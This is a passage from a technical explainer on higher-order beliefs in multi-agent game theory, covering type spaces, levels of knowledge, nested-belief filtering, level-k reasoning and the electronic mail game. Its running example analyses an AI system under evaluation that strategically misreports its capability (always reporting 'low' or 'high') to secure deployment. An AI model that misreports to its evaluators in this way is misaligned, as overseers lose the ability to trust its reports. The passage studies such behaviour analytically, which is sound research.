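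II-MAIDs therefore cannot represent any situation that the trees cannot, although a MAID is more compact and shows directly what each agent can see. Because the two are equivalent, a theorem about the trees also applies to II-MAIDs. If the set of models is finite, each variable has finitely many values, and agents remember what they saw and did, then the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent expects to gain by changing only its own.

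The equivalence applies only to the stage at which each agent knows its own beliefs. A common prior also lets game theorists study the earlier stage, before the lottery assigns the types. There is no such lottery without a common prior, and the theory doesn't explain how the agents came to have their beliefs.

### Hierarchies outside any finite model

A model with N types contains at most N belief hierarchies, one per type. Game theorists call the space of all possible hierarchies the universal type space. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that this space is very large even when the world has finitely many states. With two states, a first-order belief can be any probability between 0 and 1, so there are uncountably many hierarchies. There are only countably many finite descriptions, such as programs, so most hierarchies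 have no finite description.

Mertens and Zamir also proved that a finite set of types can approximate any self-contained part of the universal space as closely as one likes, which offers some reassurance to the many game theorists who assume finitely many states. Closeness applies to each order separately, so for any fixed number of orders, some finite model comes close on all of them but may be far off on higher orders. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) point out in *Topologies on types* that an agent's reasonable choices may differ greatly from those of the types that approximate it.

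A finite model also limits the order of belief at which its types can first differ. Suppose two agents have N types in all, and each agent's types start in a single group. We first split the groups by first-order beliefs. We then split them by the joint probabilities that types assign to the state of the world and the other agent's new groups, which separates types with different second-order beliefs. Further rounds do the same for higher orders.

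Every round that separates types adds at least one group. We start with two groups and can never have more than N, so at most N−2 rounds can separate types. Once a round separates nothing, every later round starts from the same groups and separates nothing either. Two types that have the same beliefs up to order N−2 therefore have the same beliefs at every order.

In the alarm model, the first round separates all four types, but some models need all N−2 rounds. One such model has six types, with the odd-numbered types belonging to one agent and the even-numbered types to the other. Type 6 is unsure whether some fact is true. Each of types 1 to 5 is certain that the fact is true and that the other agent is the next-numbered type. Types 1 and 3 differ only from the fourth order upwards. Type 3 believes that type 4 believes that type 5 believes that type 6 is unsure of the fact, whereas type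 1 believes that type 2 believes that type 3 believes that type 4 is certain of it.

Conversely, an agent needs a model with at least k+2 types to tell apart two counterparts whose beliefs first differ at order k. A model with only a few types still produces beliefs of every order, but above the first few orders, each belief follows from the lower-order ones.

As a result, an agent in a small model may have to hold strong beliefs about other minds. In S^A, everyone is certain of S^A, so the AI system has to believe that its mistaken view is common knowledge. A real system might well mistake an honesty test for a capability test without having firm views about what the evaluator expects it to think. But in the two-model version, the system has firm views at every order, because the set contains no model in which anyone doubts S^A.

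Finite type models assume that every agent knows what each possible type believes. In the alarm example, the evaluator has to know that a highly capable system expects an alarm with probability exactly 0.9. If the evaluator thinks the system might expect one with probability 0.7 instead, the model needs more system types. If the system isn't sure whether the evaluator has this doubt, the model also needs more evaluator types. A modeller can include any particular doubt, but each one makes the table larger.

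Certainty causes another difficulty when an agent observes something it thought impossible. Conditioning can't determine what the agent should believe next, because the observation has ruled out every model it considered. Foxabbott and colleagues allow agents to give the correct game a probability of zero, so they require each policy to specify an action even for situations the agent considers impossible.

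### Knowledge and belief

Knowledge is simpler than belief in this respect, because what a group knows about a fact always has a finite description. The mathematician Rohit Parikh studied such questions for networks of computers in *Levels of Knowledge in Distributed Computing* (1986), and later with Krasucki. In *Levels of Knowledge, Games, and Group Action*, Parikh defines a group's level of knowledge of a fact as the list of all true statements, of any length, of the form "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows the fact". The agents are perfect reasoners, and the statements are true or false, without probabilities.

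In one of Parikh's examples, Bob is giving a seminar talk and wants Ann to know about it, but he doesn't want her to come out of politeness. He therefore wants to know that Ann knows about the talk, without Ann knowing that he knows this. Telling her himself would make the talk common knowledge. Instead, he can have a student mention it to her without saying that the message comes from him.

Here a stands for "Ann knows that" and b for "Bob knows that". Bob wants the statement ba to be true and aba to be false. Whatever an agent knows is true, so removing a "knows that" from a true statement leaves a true statement. For example, if Ann knows that Bob knows something, then Ann knows it too. It follows that adding letters to a false statement cannot make it true. If aba is false, so are abab, baba and every longer alternation, because they all contain its letters in the same order. Repeating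 a letter, as in aab, adds nothing, because agents know what they know. Only a, b, ab, ba and bab can still be true. If all five are true, the single false statement aba is enough to describe the whole endless hierarchy.

Parikh proves that something similar holds for any number of agents and any level of knowledge. The proof uses Graham Higman's theorem that a collection of strings over a finite alphabet must be finite if no string in it contains all the letters of another in the same order. The shortest false statements form such a collection, so there are finitely many of them, and they determine whether any other statement is true. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time, can then check any statement in time proportional to its length. Each level of knowledge therefore corresponds to a regular language, which is a set of strings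 that such a machine can recognise. There are only countably many regular languages, so there are only countably many levels of knowledge.

Parikh and Eric Pacuit also show that every set of statements with the striking-out property is the level of knowledge in some finite model made of possible worlds.

The argument fails for beliefs, because they can be false. In the evaluation example, the human believes that the AI system believes this is a capability test. Striking out "the AI system believes" leaves a false statement, that the human believes this is a capability test. Parikh reports that he and Pacuit found uncountably many levels of rational belief, more than any finite notation can cover, although the paper leaves the proof to a later publication. Agents can therefore always summarise what they know about a fact if they are never wrong about each other, but they may not be able to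 if they might be wrong.

### Updating the model as agents act

A finite model that covers an agent's current situation may be too small after the next observation. Each agent's observations are private, so the others have to allow for everything it might have observed. If an agent hears one of two sounds at each step, it has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, and each could lead to a different belief.

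Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling (2008), in *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, developed an algorithm that tries to keep the model small as this happens. Their main example is a cooperative version of the tiger game with two agents, in which only the listener can hear the tiger's roars and only the opener can open doors. The listener signals "left" or "right" once it gives more than 0.8 probability to the tiger being on one side. When the opener's own probability for one side passes the same threshold, it opens the other door. The tiger then moves to a random door and the game starts again.

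Each agent has to follow the other's beliefs just to keep track of the tiger. When the opener receives the signal for "left", it infers that the tiger is probably on the left, since otherwise the listener would be unlikely to have reached that view. The listener never observes what the opener does, so to know when the roars it has heard have become useless, it has to work out when the opener will be confident enough to open a door. To follow the other's beliefs over time, each agent also has to account for what the other thinks it believes.

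The algorithm keeps two kinds of sequences. A trajectory is a possible course of events, with all the states of the world and all the agents' actions. A history is what one agent might have done and observed so far. For each agent, the algorithm stores two sets of probabilities:

- how likely each trajectory is, from the point of view of an agent with a given history
- how likely the agent is to have a given history if a certain trajectory took place

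A history works like a type here. To find what the opener believes about the tiger, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of the trajectories that end with the tiger on each side. To find what the opener believes about the listener's beliefs, it looks up which histories the listener would probably have in each of those trajectories. The algorithm can repeat this for beliefs of any order, but it computes only the orders that an agent's policy uses.

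After each step, the algorithm extends every sequence by one state, action or observation and multiplies the sequence's probability by the probability of the new element. To find the probability of another agent's action, it applies that agent's policy to the beliefs the agent would hold after each possible history.

Three simplifications reduce the number of sequences without changing any of the current beliefs:

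- The algorithm drops sequences that all the agents know to be impossible. During the first few steps of the tiger game, for example, both agents always listen.
- It merges histories that lead to the same beliefs. The order of the roars doesn't matter, only how many came from each side, so the 1,024 histories after ten roars reduce to 11.
- It starts afresh when it becomes common knowledge how likely each state of the world is, as when both agents know that a door has just been opened.

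With all three simplifications, each update in the tiger game took a fraction of a second however long the game had lasted, and the beliefs were exact. When Zettlemoyer and colleagues switched any of them off, updates slowed as the game went on. So constant-time updates depend on the problem having the right structure, and in the worst case the number of sequences still grows exponentially.

For harder problems, the algorithm also removes the least likely sequences from any distribution with more than N of them and rescales the rest. Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested this in a task where two robots on a three-by-four grid push a large box together and then each push a small one. Their movements fail 10% of the time. Without this pruning, the algorithm could not get past the fifth step. With N = 100, it ran in reasonable time and its estimates were close to the frequencies in 10,000 simulated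 runs. Errors were largest around the tenth step and shrank as the robots finished.

They also used the muddy children puzzle, in which each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own and learns that at least one forehead is muddy. In each round, children who know they are muddy raise their hands. If only one child is muddy, that child sees only clean foreheads and raises a hand in the first round. If no one does, at least two children are muddy, so a child who sees only one muddy forehead raises a hand in the second round. With m muddy children, all m raise their hands in round m, so the reasoning gets deeper as m grows. The algorithm reproduced this for up to ten agents in a few seconds per step, without removing unlikely histories. When each observation of a forehead had a 10% chance of being wrong, it handled up to five agents and had to remove unlikely histories.

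These results depend on the strong assumption that the agents cooperate and that every agent's policy is common knowledge. Under this assumption, all the nested beliefs can be derived from one description of the world, whereas an I-POMDP needs a separate specification of how each agent models the others. But an evaluator usually doesn't know an AI system's policy, and finding it out may be the purpose of the test. The algorithm also only updates beliefs and doesn't specify how the agents should choose their policies.

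The experiments tested higher-order beliefs only indirectly. In all three problems, agents act on their first-order beliefs, and in the box-pushing task, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured errors only in those beliefs. Accurate first-order beliefs require good predictions of what the other agent will do, so large mistakes about its beliefs would probably have shown up, but small errors at higher orders might not have.

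### Acting on all the orders at once

An agent may need only one number that depends on every order of belief, rather than the beliefs themselves. Suppose that in the alarm example, high capability counts as 1 and low capability as 0. The evaluator and the system each name a number, and each wants its number to be halfway between the true value and the other's number. The evaluator's best number depends on what it thinks the capability is, what it thinks the system will say, what it thinks the system thinks the evaluator will say, and so on. This number is an infinite sum of higher-order expectations in which each order counts half as much as the one before.

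But there are only four types, so four equations settle the matter. For the evaluator who saw an alarm, the equation is

```
x(alarm) = 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · [0.6 · x(high) + 0.4 · x(low)]
```

and the other three have the same form. The solution is 0.56 for an evaluator who saw an alarm, 0.16 for one who did not, 0.76 for a system with high capability and 0.16 for one with low capability. These numbers take every order into account, although nobody has to compute a second-order belief.

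Economists have a harder version of this problem, because their models often run for an unlimited time and agents receive new private information in every period. The number of possible histories, and so the number of types, has no limit. Huo and Takayama (2024), in *Rational Expectations Models with Higher-Order Beliefs*, prove that in a large class of models a few numbers can replace the agents' entire history of information. For decades, a common view was that the whole history might matter.

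In their introductory example, a very large number of agents each choose a number in every period. They want it to be close to a changing quantity ξ, such as the state of the economy, and to the average choice a. The weight on the average choice is α, and the weight on ξ is 1−α. The quantity ξ keeps a fraction ρ of its value from one period to the next and receives a random shock. Each agent sees only a private, noisy signal of it. The average choice is then

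```
a_t = (1−α) · (E¹[ξ_t] + α · E²[ξ_t] + α² · E³[ξ_t] + …)
```

where E¹ is the agents' average expectation, E² is their average expectation of that average, and so on. Tracking each of these separately would take more variables at each order, without end. The sum, however, follows a simple rule:

```
a_t = ϑ · a_{t−1} + (1 − ϑ/ρ) · ξ_t
```

The constant ϑ depends on ρ, α and the amount of noise. To follow the average choice, an economist needs only its last value and the current value of ξ. An individual agent uses the same formula with its own last choice and its newest signal, so it has to remember just one number.

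For example, suppose ρ is 0.9 and the noise has the same variance as the shocks. If agents don't care about each other's choices (α = 0), ϑ is about 0.36 and the current value of ξ has a weight of about 0.60. If they care a lot (α = 0.8), ϑ rises to about 0.62 and the weight falls to about 0.31. Choices then respond more slowly to news, because higher-order expectations change less than first-order ones. In the alarm example, the averages likewise moved back towards 0.4 at each order.

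To find the rule, Huo and Takayama treat an agent's behaviour as an unknown set of weights on all its past signals, without guessing in advance which variables matter. They then look for weights that are the best choice for each agent when everyone else uses them too. They show that the same approach works for linear models in which the signals follow a finite ARMA process, where the current value is a weighted sum of a limited number of past values and random shocks. If such a model has a unique solution, the outcome also follows a finite ARMA process.

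The reduction to a few numbers works only for the particular weighted sum of expectations that agents act on. An agent could not use the same numbers to report its seventh-order expectation or to act on a different combination of orders.

The result may also fail when agents learn from outcomes that they produce together, such as prices. Huo and Takayama change the example so that agents see one noisy signal of the latest shock and another of the average choice. They prove that no finite number of variables can then describe the outcome exactly. The way the average choice moves affects what agents learn from it, which in turn affects how it moves. If everyone assumed that it followed some finite process, their responses would make it follow a different one. This happens even when α is zero, because agents still have to work out what others believed to interpret their choices.

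The opener in the tiger game also learns from another agent's choices, but opening a door resets the game, so earlier information no longer matters. Without such resets, an agent may need an approximation. Huo and Takayama propose one that starts with a finite process for the average choice, computes how agents would respond to it, and repeats the calculation using the result. In their numerical example, the outcome barely changed after the second round.

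## Reasoning to a fixed depth

A finite type model gives an agent beliefs of every order, including orders the agent may never think about. An agent can instead reason to a fixed depth, starting from a level-0 model whose behaviour is given. It computes the best response to that behaviour, then the best response to that response, and so on up to its own decision. The levels of an I-POMDP work in the same way.

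### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues define a version of the II-MAID with finite depth. A model in the set may now fix some agents' policies in advance. An agent with a fixed policy has no beliefs in that model and counts as part of the environment, like the weather. The depths build up as follows:

- A depth-0 subjective MAID for an agent fixes everyone else's policy. Only one agent still has decisions to make, so this is an ordinary single-agent problem.
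- A depth-k subjective MAID for an agent consists of a game and a belief for each of the other agents. These beliefs cover subjective MAIDs of depth k−1 or less, and at least one of them gives positive probability to a model of depth exactly k−1.
- A depth-k II-MAID has the actual game at the top, with beliefs of this kind for every agent.

The solution method is recursive best response, which solves the deepest modelled agents first:

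1. Find the models of depth 1. Agents in these models have beliefs only about depth-0 models, in which nobody else's behaviour is open.
2. Compute the best policy for each of these agents. If an agent makes several decisions in a row, start with the last one, choose the action with the highest expected payoff given what the agent has seen, fix it, and go on to the decision before it.
3. Write these policies into the depth-1 models and delete the beliefs they came from. Those models now have depth 0.
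4. Repeat. Each pass lowers the depth of the whole II-MAID by one, so after k passes the actual game contains a policy for every agent.

The method needs every agent to have a response to each situation it could face, where a situation consists of what the agent sees when it decides and which actions it can take. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore assume open-mindedness, which means that if an agent could face a situation in some model, its beliefs in that model must give positive probability to at least one game where the same situation can arise. This condition would fail if the human in the capability test, who sees only a report, were certain of being in the honesty test, where the true capability is also visible. The human's beliefs would then contain no game in which to work out a response to a report alone.

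Open-mindedness concerns what the rules of a game allow, so it does not address the case where an allowed event has zero probability. If the level-0 model has the AI system always reporting "low", the human in the capability test assigns probability zero to a report of "high". If the system reports "high" anyway, Bayes' rule does not determine what the human should believe about the capability, so the expected payoff in step 2 is undefined.

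### The trouble with Nash equilibrium

Foxabbott and colleagues developed this method because they think Nash equilibrium gives odd answers when agents have inconsistent beliefs. Their example is the original two-model version of the evaluation, in which the AI system mistakes an honesty test for a capability test and thinks it is common knowledge that the test measures capability.

The human's policy has to cover both tests. But the human is certain that the test is about honesty, so the policy's choices in the capability test don't affect the payoff the human expects. A Nash equilibrium therefore allows any behaviour in the capability test, including deploying at random. Suppose the human deploys at random in that test and deploys only truthful systems in the honesty test, while the AI system always reports "low". The system expects a random decision whatever it reports, so it can't gain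 by changing its policy. The human can't either, so this is an equilibrium.

But the system has no reason to expect a random decision. It believes that the human also thinks this is a capability test. A human who thought so would deploy a system that always reports "low", because the report would carry no information and deploying would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 on average, compared with 0 for not deploying.

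Recursive best response rules this out, since each agent that has beliefs plays a best response to them. Foxabbott and colleagues say their solution respects common knowledge of rationality, but this is true only above the bottom of the chain, where an agent follows its fixed policy whether or not that policy serves its interests.

Besides truncation, one could get rid of the random human by requiring best responses in every model in the set, including those that agents mistakenly believe in. Bayesian equilibrium has this requirement, and Foxabbott and colleagues prove that one exists in the tree version of these games if the sets of possible situations and actions are finite. They do not extend the result to II-MAIDs, because they define Bayesian equilibrium for the stage before agents learn their types, which II-MAIDs leave out.

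### The evaluation example at depth 3

To apply their method, Foxabbott and colleagues replace the infinite hierarchy with one of depth 3, which lets them solve the game in three passes. The AI system now believes that the human expects it to report its capability truthfully, perhaps because people expect truthfulness by default.

| Pass | Agent solved | Test the agent believes in | What it expects of the other | Best policy |
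|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human as the AI system imagines them | Capability | Truthful reports | Deploy after "low" only |
| 2 | The AI system | Capability | Deployment after "low" only | Always report "low" |
| 3 | The actual human | Honesty | Reports of "low" only | Deploy if the report is true |

Foxabbott and colleagues do not calculate the resulting payoffs, but we can work them out from their numbers. The AI system expects the human to deploy it every time, for a payoff of 1. In fact the human deploys it only when its capability is low, so the system gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and the human gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the system always told the truth, the human would always deploy it and both would get 1. The system's mistake about the test therefore lowers its own payoff by 0.2 and the human's by 0.1.

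The actual human correctly predicts what the system will do but doesn't need the prediction. The human can check the report against the true capability, so deploying truthful systems is the best policy whatever the human believes about the system. A human with no model of the system would do just as well.

### Changing the level-0 model

Now suppose, in a variant that is not in the paper, that the AI system believes the human expects it to report the opposite of the truth. The imagined human reads "high" as low capability and deploys only after that report. The system's best response is to always report "high", again expecting to be deployed every time. But the report is now false whenever the capability is low, which is 90% of the time. The system gets 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, and the human gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

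If the imagined human instead expects a random report, the report gives them no information. They deploy whichever report they receive, since deploying is still worth 0.4 on average. The system thinks its report makes no difference, so every policy is a best response and the method does not determine which one the system will choose.

| Behaviour at level 0 | Imagined human deploys after | AI system reports | AI system's payoff | Human's payoff |
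|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "Low" | Always "low" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Opposite of the truth | "High" | Always "high" | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random | Either report | Anything | Between −1 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 |

In all three rows, the real test is the same and the AI system misunderstands it in the same way. The outcome depends entirely on what the system believes the human expects of it, which the modeller has assumed.

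An equilibrium analysis would not determine the outcome either. If the capability test were common knowledge, it would have one equilibrium where the system always reports "low" and the human deploys only after "low", and another with "high" in place of "low". The level-0 model determines which of the two the method predicts. This is useful if there is evidence for the level-0 model, for instance if evaluators usually take reports at face value. Without such evidence, the prediction is definite but no better founded than the level-0 model itself.

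### One level below, or a mixture of levels

Economists have studied truncated reasoning mostly in people playing a game for the first time. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) compares the two most common models. In both, a level-0 player follows a fixed rule, called the anchor, which is often to choose at random or to take an especially obvious action.

In the classic level-k model, a level-k player is certain that the other player is at level k−1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the other player could be at any lower level. There is a distribution f over levels in the population, and a level-k player cuts it off below k and rescales it:

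```
f_k(t) = f(t) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]      for t = 0, 1, …, k−1
```

A small game from the same paper illustrates the difference. Player 1 chooses a column and player 2 chooses a row. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | U | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| c | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| r | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |

Players who reason without limit, and assume that everyone else does too, end up at U and l. Player 2 never chooses r, because l is always better for them. Once r is ruled out, D is worse for player 1 than either U or M. Once D is also ruled out, l is better than c for player 2, and player 1's best response to l is U.

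Now let the anchor be D for player 1 and r for player 2. Each entry in the next table is the best response to the other player's action in the row above.

| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | r |
| 1 | D | c |
| 2 | M | c |
| 3 | M | l |
| 4 and above | U | l |

Level-k players therefore reach U and l by level 4, but players in the cognitive hierarchy model may never do so. For example, if levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, levels 0 and 1 make up about 56% of the population, and player 1 chooses D at both. Player 2 prefers c to l as long as D is more likely than M. At every level from 1 upwards, player 2 believes that most opponents are at level 0 or 1, and so chooses c. Player 1's best response from level 2 upwards is M.

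The mixture also helps with the gap in open-mindedness. When level k−1 has a single best action, a level-k player is certain that the other player will take it, and cannot interpret any other action. A cognitive hierarchy player instead gives some probability to every lower level. In the capability test, a human who expects the AI system always to report "low", but allows even a small chance that it tells the truth, can conclude from a report of "high" that the system is telling the truth.

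Players may also be unsure of each other's anchor. Murayama (2015) gives a condition under which an equilibrium survives this uncertainty. The condition requires players to assign only a small probability to others who reason to great depth, and some equilibria survive in the cognitive hierarchy model but not in the level-k model. This makes sense because a high-level player in the level-k model is certain that the other player reasons almost as deeply.

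Both models have done well in experiments. Liu and Ziegler mention two examples that standard equilibrium analysis misses: bidders overpay in auctions because they overlook what winning implies about the other bids, and people exaggerate when they can send each other messages.

### Why people stop reasoning

The success of these models doesn't settle what a level is. A person who acts like a level-2 player may be unable to think any further, or may be able to but expect others to stop at level 1. The two explanations predict different behavior when the opponent changes, since only the second person would play differently against a chess champion.

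Liu and Ziegler separate the explanations by modelling levels as types in Harsanyi's sense. A player's type k determines what the player believes about the other player's type. A separate number n is how many steps the player reasons about rationality. A player with n = 1 maximises their own payoff, a player with n = 2 also believes that the other player does so, and so on. Type 0 gets the same payoff whatever happens, so any behaviour is rational for it. Liu and Ziegler can therefore treat the anchor as a belief that other players have about type 0.

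Liu and Ziegler impose two conditions on players' beliefs. Players expect type 0 to follow the anchor, and they are certain that the other player's type is lower than their own. Liu and Ziegler call the actions that remain possible under these two conditions alone downward rationalizable. They prove that reasoning more than k steps never changes which actions are possible for type k. In their model, every player can reason without limit, but type k behaves as if it stopped after k steps because it believes the other player will behave as if they stopped sooner.

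Adding a third condition recovers the familiar models. If type k is certain of facing type k−1 and reasons at least k steps, it behaves exactly like a level-k player. If its beliefs about the other player's type follow the truncated distribution instead, it behaves like a player in the cognitive hierarchy model.

The prediction is less precise with fewer than k steps of reasoning. In the game above, type 4 of player 1 chooses U after four steps. If the same type reasons for only two steps, it knows that player 2 will not choose r but has not worked out whether to expect l or c, so it might choose U or M.

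The two basic conditions alone exclude very little. With the same anchor as before, type 1 of player 1 can only choose D, type 2 can choose D or M, and type 4 can choose any of the three actions. The range grows with the level because a higher type has more lower types to form beliefs about. Liu and Ziegler show that if the anchor is also unknown, the theory excludes only dominated actions, and r is the only such action in this game. As in the evaluation example, most of the predictive power comes from assumptions about the level-0 player and about whom each player believes they are facing.

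In a 2026 revision of the paper, Liu and Ziegler argue that experimenters who summarise behaviour as a distribution of "levels" mix up the two dimensions. In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026) write that, according to recent experiments, people often stop reasoning because of their beliefs about others, not because they have reached their own limit. They add that it is not yet clear how generally this holds, since the two causes are hard to separate, and they propose an experimental method for separating them.

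### Coarse beliefs

Kets represents finite depth without a level-0 model. A player of finite depth has an ordinary belief about the other player's type, but cannot tell some of the possible types apart.

*Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) gives an example in which Ann and Bob are unsure whether the state of the world is high or low, and Bob has four possible types.

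| Bob's type | Believes the state is | Believes that Ann believes it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High |
| 2 | High | Low |
| 3 | Low | High |
| 4 | Low | Low |

If Ann has depth 2, she can think about Bob's first-order beliefs but not his second-order ones. She therefore puts types 1 and 2 into one group and types 3 and 4 into another. She can assign a probability to each group, and so to Bob believing that the state is high. She has no probability for type 1 alone, so she has no view about whether Bob thinks she believes that the state is high. This differs from being unsure, which would mean assigning a probability such as 0.5.

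Ann's groups depend on Bob's beliefs, which depend in turn on how he groups Ann's types. Kets shows that the definition is still not circular, because the groupings needed for depth 2 depend only on beliefs about the state, those for depth 3 depend only on beliefs about the depth-2 groups, and so on. These types can represent any belief hierarchy of finite or infinite depth. However, no single model of this kind contains all the others, whereas the universal type space contains all models of players with infinite depth.

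Ann can still have some beliefs of very high order. Suppose everyone has heard an announcement, and all of Ann's and Bob's types are certain of its content. Then types 1 and 2 both believe that Ann believes the announcement. Ann can be certain of this without telling the two types apart, and the same holds at every higher order. So the announcement is common belief between Ann and Bob, even though both have depth 2. This fits the observation that people manage eye contact easily but get lost in the sentence about Nixon and Dean.

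Ann also doesn't have to think Bob is less sophisticated than she is. In the example, both players have depth 2 and all their types reason equally far. By contrast, a level-k player always believes the other player is at a lower level.

### Equilibrium between players of finite depth

Without a level-0 model, the calculation has no starting point, so Kets defines an equilibrium instead. As usual, each type must play a best response to the other player's strategy. Each player's strategy must also be comprehensible to the other, meaning that it prescribes the same behaviour for types the other player cannot tell apart. If Bob invested as type 1 but not as type 2, Ann could not compute her expected payoff, because she has no probability for either type alone.

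This extra condition rules out some equilibria. Kets proves that every equilibrium between players of finite depth corresponds to one in a suitable standard type model, but any standard type model used to represent such players has, in some game, an equilibrium that they could not play. An analyst who treats people as if they reasoned without limit will therefore sometimes predict behaviour that depends on distinctions those people never draw.

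A finite type model, in which beliefs up to some order k determine all the higher ones, does not limit players to a finite depth of reasoning. A player who can think about others' beliefs of order k in such a model can also work out their beliefs of order k+1 and every order after that, and so has infinite depth.

*Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, 2016) extends Kets's framework to games that last for several steps. In its example, a robot and a human collect food. The human can pick up one item alone for a payoff of 1, or help the robot lift a heavier one, which gives each of them 1.5. But the human may dislike robots, and would then get only 1 from working together. The robot gets nothing if the human works alone, so it has to estimate whether the human dislikes robots.

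At each step, both players see the new state of the world and the other's last action. Each player then multiplies the probability of every type it can distinguish by how likely that type was to take the observed action, and rescales the results to sum to one. In equilibrium, every strategy is a best response at each stage of the game and is comprehensible to every type of the other player.

Such an equilibrium does not always exist, because one player's best response may be one that the other cannot comprehend. In *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi do not see this as a serious limitation, since some equilibria are too complicated for minds of finite capacity. But it is a drawback for a designer who needs the robot to act in every game, and recursive best response does not share it.

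Finding an equilibrium also takes a search through combinations of strategies, whereas recursive best response solves each modelled agent once. Chandrasekaran and colleagues restrict probabilities to a grid and look for combinations in which everyone's strategy is a best response. If there are N agents with A actions and T types each, the game has H steps, and the grid has a spacing of τ, the time for the main check is on the order of

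```
N · (1/τ)^(A · T · N · H)
```

With two agents, two actions, four types and probabilities in tenths, this number is about 10^16 for one step and 10^32 for two. Requiring strategies to be comprehensible removes many of them from the search. Merging types that behave alike also helps.

### Finite and infinite depth together

Some people can follow a chain of reasoning to its end but doubt that others will. *All Types Naive and Canny* (Heifetz and Kets, 2012) cites participants in an experiment who had worked out what unlimited reasoning implied and then wrote that not everyone would reason that way. Such a person has infinite depth but gives positive probability to players of finite depth, and so does not fit a model with only one kind of player.

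Heifetz and Kets build a type space that contains types of both finite and infinite depth. A type of depth 0 has no beliefs. A type of finite depth k > 0 has beliefs only about the world and types of lower depth, as in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. A type of infinite depth can have beliefs about types of any depth, finite or infinite. For example, it might assign probability ½ to a type of depth 1, ¼ to a type of depth 2, and so on.

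Heifetz and Kets construct the space order by order, keeping at each order both the hierarchies that end there and those that continue. Only adding the finite hierarchies to the usual universal type space would leave out types like the one in this example. The usual universal type space is the part of their space in which it is common belief that everyone has infinite depth.

This space is less general than the models with coarse beliefs. Its finite types cannot have common knowledge of anything informative, so two people of finite depth could not have common knowledge that they have made eye contact. But the space is easier to use and closer to the models that experimenters fit to data.

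Heifetz and Kets use it to test a well-known result about global games, in which players want to coordinate but each sees only a slightly noisy private signal of the payoffs. If it is common belief that everyone reasons without limit, a player has only one reasonable action at almost every signal. Heifetz and Kets show that a "grain of naiveté" is enough to make both actions reasonable again. This can happen even if all the players have infinite depth and are sure that the others do too, as long as they think that others think, at some distant order, that someone might have finite depth.

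## When the omitted levels change the decision

The number of orders of belief an agent needs depends on the game. A few are enough when each order matters much less than the one before, but in some games a doubt at the hundredth order can change which action is best.

### A game in which high orders fade

In the alarm example, the evaluator and the AI system each chose a number halfway between the true capability and the other's number. Now let two agents give any weight b between 0 and 1 to the other's number, and the remaining 1−b to the state of the world, s. Agent 1's best choice is then

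```
a₁ = (1−b) · E₁[s] + b · E₁[a₂]
```

where E₁ is agent 1's expectation. Agent 2's choice follows the same rule with the roles reversed. Substituting it into the formula gives

```
a₁ = (1−b) · (E₁[s] + b · E₁E₂[s]) + b² · E₁E₂[a₁]
```

Each further substitution adds one more order of expectation about the state and multiplies the last term by b again. After K orders, the weights on the expectations about the state add up to

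```
(1−b) · (1 + b + b² + … + b^(K−1)) = 1 − b^K
```

so all the orders above K together have a weight of b^K. If the state lies between 0 and 1, so do both agents' best choices, and a mistake about the omitted orders can move agent 1's choice by at most b^K.

| b | Weight beyond the fifth order | Orders needed to leave less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 90 |

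An agent that stops after K orders still needs a value for the last term. A level-0 model supplies that value, and the actual error depends on it. In the alarm example, the exact choice for an evaluator who saw an alarm is 0.56 when b is 0.5 and 0.425 when b is 0.95. Suppose the evaluator computes five orders and fills in the rest with 0.4, the probability that everyone started with. The result is within 0.001 of the exact answer in both cases, because the higher-order expectations are all close to 0.4. If the evaluator instead fills in its own estimate of 0.6, the result is nearly right when b is 0.5 (0.566), but when b is 0.95 it is 0.58 instead of 0.425.

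So truncation is safe here if the agents care little about matching each other, or if the agent doing the truncating can estimate well what the higher-order beliefs converge to. Neither condition helps much in a game where a small doubt can make the other agent switch to a different action.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the standard example of such a game. The version below uses the story and payoffs from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014). Two generals in different places must each decide whether to attack a common enemy, who is strong or weak with equal probability. Each general's payoffs are as follows.

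| | The other general attacks | The other general does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a weak enemy | 1 | −2 |
| Attack a strong enemy | −2 | −2 |
| Do not attack | 0 | 0 |

Attacking a strong enemy is always a mistake. Attacking a weak one pays only if the other general attacks with a probability above 2/3.

At first, only general 1 knows how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, general 1's computer automatically sends a message to general 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. General 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of failing to arrive, and the exchange stops at the first failure. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer has sent before deciding what to do. If ε is 0.01 and the enemy is weak, the two computers send a hundred messages in total, on average.

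A general whose last message got no reply can explain the silence in two ways. Either that message failed, which had probability ε, or it arrived and the reply failed, which had probability (1−ε)ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the general's own message failed is

```
ε / (ε + (1−ε)ε) = 1 / (2−ε)
```

This is always slightly more than one half. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.5025, however many messages have already arrived.

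Now we can work out what each general does, starting with those who have sent nothing:

1. If general 1 has sent no messages, the enemy is strong, so general 1 doesn't attack.
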